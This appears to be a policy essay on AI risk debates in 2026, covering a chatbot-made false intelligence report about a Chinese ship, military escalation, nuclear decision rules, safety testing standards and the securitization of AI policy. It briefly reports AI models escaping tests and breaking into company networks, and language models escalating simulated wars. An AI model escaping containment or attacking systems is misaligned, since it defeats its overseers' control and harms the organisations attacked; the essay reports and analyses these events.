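Pentagon leaders reject extinction warnings because they want to move faster. Most of the people who say the warnings distract from nearer dangers want more caution, though for different reasons. Arms-control and military specialists fear that faulty AI will start or widen a war. Civil-liberties and accountability groups fear harm from systems already in use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments are preparing for the wrong kind of technology.

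### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that, according to an intelligence report, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's account, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air.

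The warning was false. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), a newsletter summary of the CNN story, adds that the chatbot had combined public shipping data with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Officials found the error just before the operation and called it off. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

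According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the remark about war is one person's opinion.

An earlier case suggests that war was possible but far from certain. In 1993 US intelligence wrongly suspected a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The 2026 plan was more dangerous because it involved an armed boarding during a war. Still, the 1993 case shows that analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI.

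AI probably made the 2026 mistake harder to notice. A half-formed guess usually has visible gaps that prompt readers to ask questions, but the second use of AI made this guess look like finished work. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, analysts are already supposed to describe how credible their sources are and separate evidence from judgment. A chatbot can imitate the layout of a report that meets this standard even if nobody has done that work.

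People were involved at every stage, from the analyst who asked the question to the officials who stopped the operation. The case therefore supports Richard Danzig's 2018 argument that a human check has limited value when the person checking depends on a machine for the facts. For the same reason, the human involvement that Trump and Xi reportedly promised in November would not have prevented the false report.

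### Speed and escalation

Specialists in military AI worry most about such errors when there is little time to find them. In a Lawfare podcast on nuclear decisions, a speaker said the case for using AI is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an apparent attack, and AI could pick out real threats faster than people can and list the options. But the speaker objected that automated systems failed several times during the Cold War, and people averted disaster by stepping back.

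In the best-known example, from September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. A language model could supply a fluent explanation with such an alarm, which an officer with minutes to decide might find harder to dismiss than the crude signal Petrov saw. Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who doubted that AI competition was an arms race, also told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nobody has a good answer for how to end a war that is happening at superhuman speed.

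US forces struck a school in Iran by mistake after Central Command created coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, according to preliminary findings described by Air Force Times. Software had generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) noted in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, but this doesn't establish that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

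A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a careful check took half an hour, checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a twelve-hour shift. The pace alone doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check, because commanders can check many targets before a war begins, though a building's use can change afterward.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. On this account, outdated intelligence caused the error, and AI increased the number of targets that too few trained people had to check.

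In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of imaginary countries, with eight countries in each simulation. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, and no government lets a language model run its foreign policy. The experiment is a good reason to test newer models in the roles armies give them, but it doesn't measure how dangerous those roles are.

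### Who must decide on nuclear weapons

US policy reserves decisions about nuclear weapons for people. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In the fiscal year 2025 NDAA, Congress added that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. In late 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. Brookings' *How Unchecked AI Could Trigger a Nuclear War* credits five years of unofficial talks, organised by Brookings and Tsinghua University, with preparing the way for that agreement.

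These commitments are clearest about the last step, the launch. The promise about "informing" a president is much harder to apply, because a person can read and approve a false report. A crisis that began with the boarding of a ship could also go through several stages before any nuclear rule applied.

For other weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that reads cargo manifests.

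The yearly defence law, the NDAA, could fill part of this gap. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put "robust guardrails" in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The ship incident suggests that the law could usefully require analysts to mark conclusions that came from AI and link each one to evidence that a colleague can open. It could also require a second analyst to confirm the evidence before commanders plan to use force.

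Each check would take time, and in some emergencies people would die because of the delay. A law could allow for such emergencies with an exception that a named commander has to sign. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the law, which could also set a common minimum safety standard. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post.

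### Civil-liberties and accountability groups

The Intercept, a news site that reports on surveillance and war, published two versions of the complaint that extinction warnings are a distraction in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties.

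Lennard did not try to settle whether the executives were sincere. This strengthens the argument, because a sincere warning can still distract people. But the warnings may not shift public attention, even if that would suit the industry. In late October, public anger about data centres was still making the industry's political committees cautious.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Sam Biddle (2026) complained that politicians and journalists were fixated on rogue AI but rarely asked the Department of Defense about the danger. Biddle found the usual extinction scenarios vague, whereas the ship incident involved a known tool, a known error and a planned military operation. This contrast is fair, but Biddle's claim that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species" is about as speculative as the scenarios Biddle criticised. It requires the boarding to become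 a war, the war to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone.

Two essays in the socialist magazine Jacobin argued that the warnings themselves cause harm. Richard Seymour argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that they present the technology to investors as important enough to deserve a huge share of society's resources. AI stocks fell after the September warnings, so if the warnings were a sales pitch, they worked badly at first. Branko Marcetic argued in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages its use in war and makes inexperienced users more likely to accept wrong answers. This is plausible, but no report on the ship incident suggests that the analyst trusted the chatbot because of talk of extinction.

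The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have also argued that policymakers focus too much on superintelligence and overlook unreliable AI in high-stakes work. They cited the ship incident, though Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted that nobody had yet independently verified it.

### How safe is safe enough?

The most detailed argument from this side is about engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, contrast AI testing with methods that nuclear engineers developed during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought that in a democracy society should decide how much risk it will tolerate, and experts should only measure whether a system stays within that limit. For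 nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over both tasks. They call the result "safety revisionism" because it gives old engineering terms weaker meanings. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. AI companies have used the term for claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a numerical limit or a setting.

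They make a similar complaint about general tests of ability. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, rather than vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify a military target.

Engineers often express the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL), based on how often a system fails when someone needs it. Anyone who wants to demonstrate a level by testing alone needs a certain number of trials without a failure. If p is the highest failure rate the level allows and n is the number of trials, 95 per cent confidence requires:

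(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Level | Permitted failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The trials have to resemble real use, and testers have to restart the count for each new version of a model. To show that a model meets the strictest level within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for delivering new models, they would need to run 1,000 trials a day. A computer could run that many, but someone would first have to assemble 30,000 realistic intelligence problems with known answers.

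This part of the argument is strong, and the ship incident illustrates it. A general test could hardly have shown whether a chatbot would correctly interpret a cargo manifest alongside secret intercepts. Before the incident, Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing on why standards fell. They blame talk of an arms race and talk of existential risk together, but the two have different effects. Pentagon leaders have dismissed the extinction warnings but lowered barriers for fear of falling behind China, so that fear can lower standards on its own. Anthropic, whose staff issued some of the starkest warnings, would not allow a model it thought unreliable to be used for autonomous warfare.

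A subtler, more convincing version of their complaint is that "safety" is easier for politicians to mock when people associate it with far-off scenarios. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in the same passage called for "reliable power plants", which depend largely on safety engineering.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will arrive over decades, not that AI is unimportant.

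Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and spreading those products through society. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find faults.

They also think that many safeguards belong outside the model. A model may have no information showing whether a persuasive email it helps write is for marketing or phishing, but a mail filter can still catch the phishing. They therefore prefer resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery throughout society, to restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which would make an error or a theft at any one of them more damaging. Besides objecting that extinction warnings draw attention away from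 ordinary dangers, they fear that policies designed to prevent an AI takeover could make those dangers worse.

The argument that slow adoption protects people applies least well to the armed forces, which the 2025 essay explicitly left out. It holds only if institutions are cautious, and the Pentagon has spent 2026 trying to remove the causes of delay. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a failure inside a developer's laboratory, like the test break-ins of 2026.

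In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with the researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

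They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This matters for intelligence work, where nobody can check whether a cargo is part of a weapons programme the way a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. Strong results in mathematics are therefore a poor reason to trust a chatbot's reading of a cargo manifest.

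### Testing the distraction claim

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms (such as discrimination and misinformation), or described its benefits. They then measured how worried each group was about various dangers.

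In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risks. Because participants were assigned headlines at random, differences in their earlier opinions can't easily explain the result. The sample was also large enough that a big effect would probably have shown up.

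The experiments could not reproduce the conditions of autumn 2026, when warnings filled the news for weeks. A few headlines in a survey don't displace other stories, but warnings on a front page can, because space is limited. The experiments also measured worry, and a person can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time.

Official attention, unlike concern, is limited by time and staff. A congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office. If its staff spend a month testing whether a model can evade its overseers, they can't spend that month testing how well it summarises intelligence. A senator may likewise do less about military accidents while being just as worried about them as before.

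Some events in 2026 fit the complaint. The main bills that followed the test break-ins and Jacob Coxon's warning focused on the companies that build AI, and the White House Accord did not cover military accidents. But there is little sign that officials would otherwise have paid attention to the nearer danger. Hegseth had made speed the Pentagon's priority in January, eight months before Coxon resigned. Members of Congress may also find it easier to confront a software company than a defence secretary during a war.

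The warnings may even have drawn attention to nearer dangers. The Straits Times' AFP report on the Chinese ship mentioned Coxon's resignation as background. An error by one analyst may have seemed more newsworthy because the public was already alarmed about AI. Better evidence would come from comparing what officials did before and after September, including which hearings they dropped and where they moved staff and money.

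### Where one safeguard can serve both

Many people who fear extreme risks reply that the dangers overlap, so nobody has to choose between them. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* gives an example based on the Hugging Face break-in. For several days the company did not know who had attacked it. Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, said that an attack by a Chinese model "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". If an escaped model damaged something more important during a crisis, the victim might blame a rival state and retaliate. Loss of control would then have caused the kind of accidental war that arms-control specialists fear.

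Some critics of the industry also refuse to rank the dangers. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is among them. Klare (2026) traces possible routes to extinction in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, which The Nation lists under nuclear arms.

Several safeguards would help with both near and extreme risks. Mandatory incident reporting would reveal both escaped models and false intelligence reports. Detailed logs would let investigators see what a system did and who relied on it. Independent testers with access to a model could look for deception as well as ordinary errors. Washington and Beijing could use their channel for reporting AI incidents to explain either kind of accident before the other side responded.

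The reply fails when the two dangers call for different tests. Evaluations for biological weapons or hacking measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. The model in the ship incident did its task badly, and it could have passed every such test. Inspecting developers would also miss users' mistakes. Even a very reliable model can mislead a command if an analyst gives it poor data and nobody checks the answer.

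Testing helps least against surveillance, because the harm may come from a system that works exactly as its buyer intended. In that case, greater accuracy makes the intrusion worse, and only a legal limit on what an agency may do would prevent it.

Some remedies for one danger could also worsen another. Keeping the strongest models within a few companies could make misuse less likely, but it would give those companies and the government more power over everyone else. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China so that it has time to be careful may support faster military adoption. Specialists in accidents would expect that to put more untested systems in command posts during the years when officers know least about how those systems fail.

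## Does treating AI as a security threat make it safer?

Treating AI as a security threat has helped the US government act quickly, but there is little public evidence that it has made AI safer. Officials gained access to secret expertise, could use powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, and could act without explaining themselves. The response also depends on which threat they name. Fear of hackers has led them to test and restrict models, while fear of China has more often been a reason to spare American companies from rules.

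### Speakers, audiences and emergencies

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they thought that calling something a threat both describes the world and changes it, much as saying "I do" at a wedding changes it.

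Securitization begins when a speaker with authority declares that something valued, the "referent object", may not survive. If the relevant audience agrees, the speaker can justify emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. If the audience doesn't agree, the declaration remains only a "securitizing move". A common illustration is that governments have answered terrorism with wars and mass surveillance but accept road accidents, which kill far more people, as part of ordinary life.

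People in the AI debate disagree about what needs protecting. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was about protecting the "free world" from China.

The audience is divided too. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* notes that the original theory assumes a receptive audience that simply accepts or refuses. In Washington, Trump accepted that AI hacking was urgent, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warnings, and Congress had passed none of the main bills on loss of control by early December 2026.

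*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience of artificial general intelligence that would contradict them. The events of 2026 suggest otherwise, since Trump's officials acted first on hacking, which they could measure, and took up loss of control only after models had broken out of tests.

In an emergency measure on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to withdraw its two strongest models. The 90-minute figure comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in its lawsuit over the government's unpublished rules for testing AI.

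### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Security language doesn't always lead to emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study published by Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, distinguish three ways of talking about AI:

| Approach | What the speaker describes | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An enemy or danger that will do direct harm | Takes exceptional measures, including secrecy |
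| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Takes precautions and adds safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that people can manage | Weighs the problem against other goals |

Researchers applied thirty labels to passages in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press, then counted how often each label appeared. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20 per cent of the labels concerned regulation and under 2 per cent concerned militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, about 3 per cent concerned regulation and nearly 11 per cent concerned militarization. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times.

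The counts show that government bodies talk about AI in very different ways, but they do not show that one way works better. An order instructing agencies will naturally contain more about regulation than a report on military rivalry. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also did not measure whether any audience believed what it read.

Their preference for risk management therefore rests on argument. They think the language of threats encourages a permanent sense of crisis and takes resources from other needs, while governments can manage risks openly and in cooperation with other countries. They admit that risk management can make insecurity seem normal and permanent. In the long run, they would like AI to become a subject of ordinary policymaking.

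They point out that Biden's reporting rules resembled those for medicines and aircraft, and so didn't need a security justification. But Biden had to base the rules on the Defense Production Act because Congress had passed no ordinary law authorizing them. Officials may use security powers because they lack other legal authority to act.

### What officials gain

The clearest benefit of treating AI as a security threat is access to classified expertise. A civilian tester who doesn't know which facts about nuclear weapons are secret can't tell whether a model has revealed one, but the NSA and the Department of Energy employ people who can.

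*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, describes talk of existential risk as a way to mobilise political attention, authority and resources. The attention and authority are easy to see in Washington, where rivalry with China is one of the few reasons for action on AI that both parties accept. The resources are less evident, since Trump's June 2026 order on early access to models provided no new funds and CAISI remains a small office.

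Speed also has limits, because a security programme that the White House starts by itself can still need a vote in Congress. In July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. The programme depended on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share security information, and that law was due to expire on 30 September. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official as admitting that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

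A country that acts for selfish reasons can still make others safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, which also keeps the models from terrorists. They add that states gave up biological weapons for national security reasons before they negotiated a treaty banning them. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and secretly kept a huge programme, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

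Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to move issues back into normal politics. Some critics reply that a danger such as climate change is grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control could say the same about AI. Securitization theory can't settle that disagreement, because by design it doesn't assess how serious a danger is.

### "Win first" as an argument against rules

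Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the most detailed case against the security label. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that it turns choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival, where leniency towards companies becomes the only patriotic option. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it is sound only if three assumptions are true:

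- A short burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Being first adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri disputes the first assumption with evidence that Chinese models were catching up. The second assumption is also doubtful, at least for Biden's order, which made developers file reports but didn't make them wait for permission, so its repeal can't have saved them much time. Abiri sometimes goes beyond the evidence on the third assumption, warning that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands", although AI did not clearly help novices in the largest laboratory trial.

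Companies have used security arguments to seek rules that suit them. In 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. A single national standard is reasonable to want regardless of competition with China, but a company that presents its preferred law as a matter of national security makes opposition to that law look unpatriotic.

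Treating AI as a security threat may do the most harm to cooperation with rivals. In 2023 both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but according to Abiri, its only binding commitment was to meet again. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears to argue that this is an old pattern, in which efforts to protect humanity as a whole repeatedly lost out to efforts to protect the nation during the twentieth century.

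In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht suggests that people who predict a security takeover of AI may help to bring it about. Leicht noted that American leaders had often passed up chances to frame AI as a security matter. When Trump presented the Stargate data-centre venture, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. By September 2026, though, he was saying that whoever wins AI wins.

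Abiri's argument doesn't explain all the effects of the security label. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the administration's security restrictions threaten to slow American companies and help Chinese ones. The two complaints concern different threats. Officials who name China as the danger tend to remove rules, while those who name hackers tend to add them, and the same administration has done both.

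### Chip export controls

The limits on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are the most lasting result of security language in AI policy. The Biden administration imposed them under existing export law, so it didn't need a vote in Congress. Trump has loosened some of the limits and tightened others, but has not abandoned them.

Their effect on China's progress is hard to judge. Abiri cites results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

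These figures are good evidence that controls didn't preserve a wide lead in chatbots, but China might have caught up sooner without the controls. The gap on MMLU may also have narrowed only because the best models were close to the maximum score. Abiri lists other reasons for China's progress, including cheaper training methods, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. DeepSeek trained its model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American rules. Its success could mean that controls spur invention, as Abiri suggests, or that the first rules were too loose.

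Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls had hindered innovation. Abiri doesn't say whether the companies were Chinese, and the finding is evidence about China's progress only if they were. If they were suppliers, the finding would favour the controls, because it would mean the controls had done little harm to the companies that lost sales.

The controls did make cooperation harder. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was pursuing "technological hegemony" and obstructing others' development. But the controls didn't rule out cooperation, since Trump and Xi began new talks on AI in 2026.

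The US would probably have imposed some export controls on chips to limit China's military power even if nobody had worried about catastrophic AI. Commercial interests have also shaped the controls. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is hard to reconcile with treating advanced chips as a matter of national survival. The controls may allow more time for safety work, but they don't require anyone to do it.

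### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick rejected national security as a reason to regulate AI companies but accepted it as a reason to keep testing their models.

The security framing probably helped CAISI survive while Vice President JD Vance was mocking concern about safety, because an office that described its work as safety research would have been an easy target. Since its testers remained, CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

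The narrower mandate had drawbacks. Lutnick's list of dangers left out loss of control, and about a year later OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company. CAISI has also stopped publishing its results, so outsiders can't learn from its work or check it.

A change of president could explain most of this without any theory of securitization. "Safety" had become associated with Biden, and the new administration wanted lighter rules. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute still publishes detailed results, including its December 2026 report on how OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. A security label therefore doesn't require an office to stop publishing. But the British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, so the difference between the two offices may come from money as well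 as politics.

### The unpublished testing framework

The secret rules for testing new models are the clearest example of both the benefits and the drawbacks. Trump took office opposed to AI regulation. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June order as an attempt to reconcile that position with the recognition that the government couldn't ignore AI's security risks. Calling the programme cybersecurity let the administration review models before release without admitting that it was regulating them.

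Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) called Trump's plan more or less the same as Biden's from 2023. That overstates the similarity, because Biden's order required companies to report their own tests and didn't set up a period of early government access. But the two are similar enough to suggest that Trump's allies accepted as a security measure something they had earlier attacked as red tape.

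On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with invited companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Uninvited companies, outside researchers and allied governments had to guess what it contained.

In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit over the text, but the White House cyber office then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. To withhold the framework, officials cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and internal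 government deliberations.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But Protect Democracy points out that Trump's order calls for classifying only the method of measuring a model's abilities. A hacker would gain little from knowing how long a review may last, how a company can become a "trusted partner" or how it can appeal. It is also strange to apply the exemption for internal deliberations to a document that officials had discussed with companies.

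Secrecy causes practical problems. Protect Democracy argued that California legislators were voting on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and that investors and independent evaluators were also making decisions without that information. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a White House that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech. Allen noted when announcing the lawsuit that the administration already has a record of playing companies off against one another, though nobody has shown that it has done so through the framework.

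The companies that take part know the rules and may gain an advantage over smaller rivals that don't know them. But they also face the delays, and OpenAI said in June that this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

Security language may not have caused the tests or the secrecy. Mondaq, which publishes legal analysis, attributes the June order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on a large scale. On this account, officials changed their minds because of what the models could do, and adopted the security language afterward. The secrecy also fits a wider practice that Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described as a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration intervenes in one company after another without stating any rules. An administration that had campaigned against AI regulation might well have wanted to keep its own regulation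 quiet, even if it had never described AI as a security threat.

Nobody outside the process can tell whether the reviews have made any model safer. The government could make that easier to judge without revealing its tests. It could publish the seven pages with the technical details removed, and report how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and how often developers changed something as a result.
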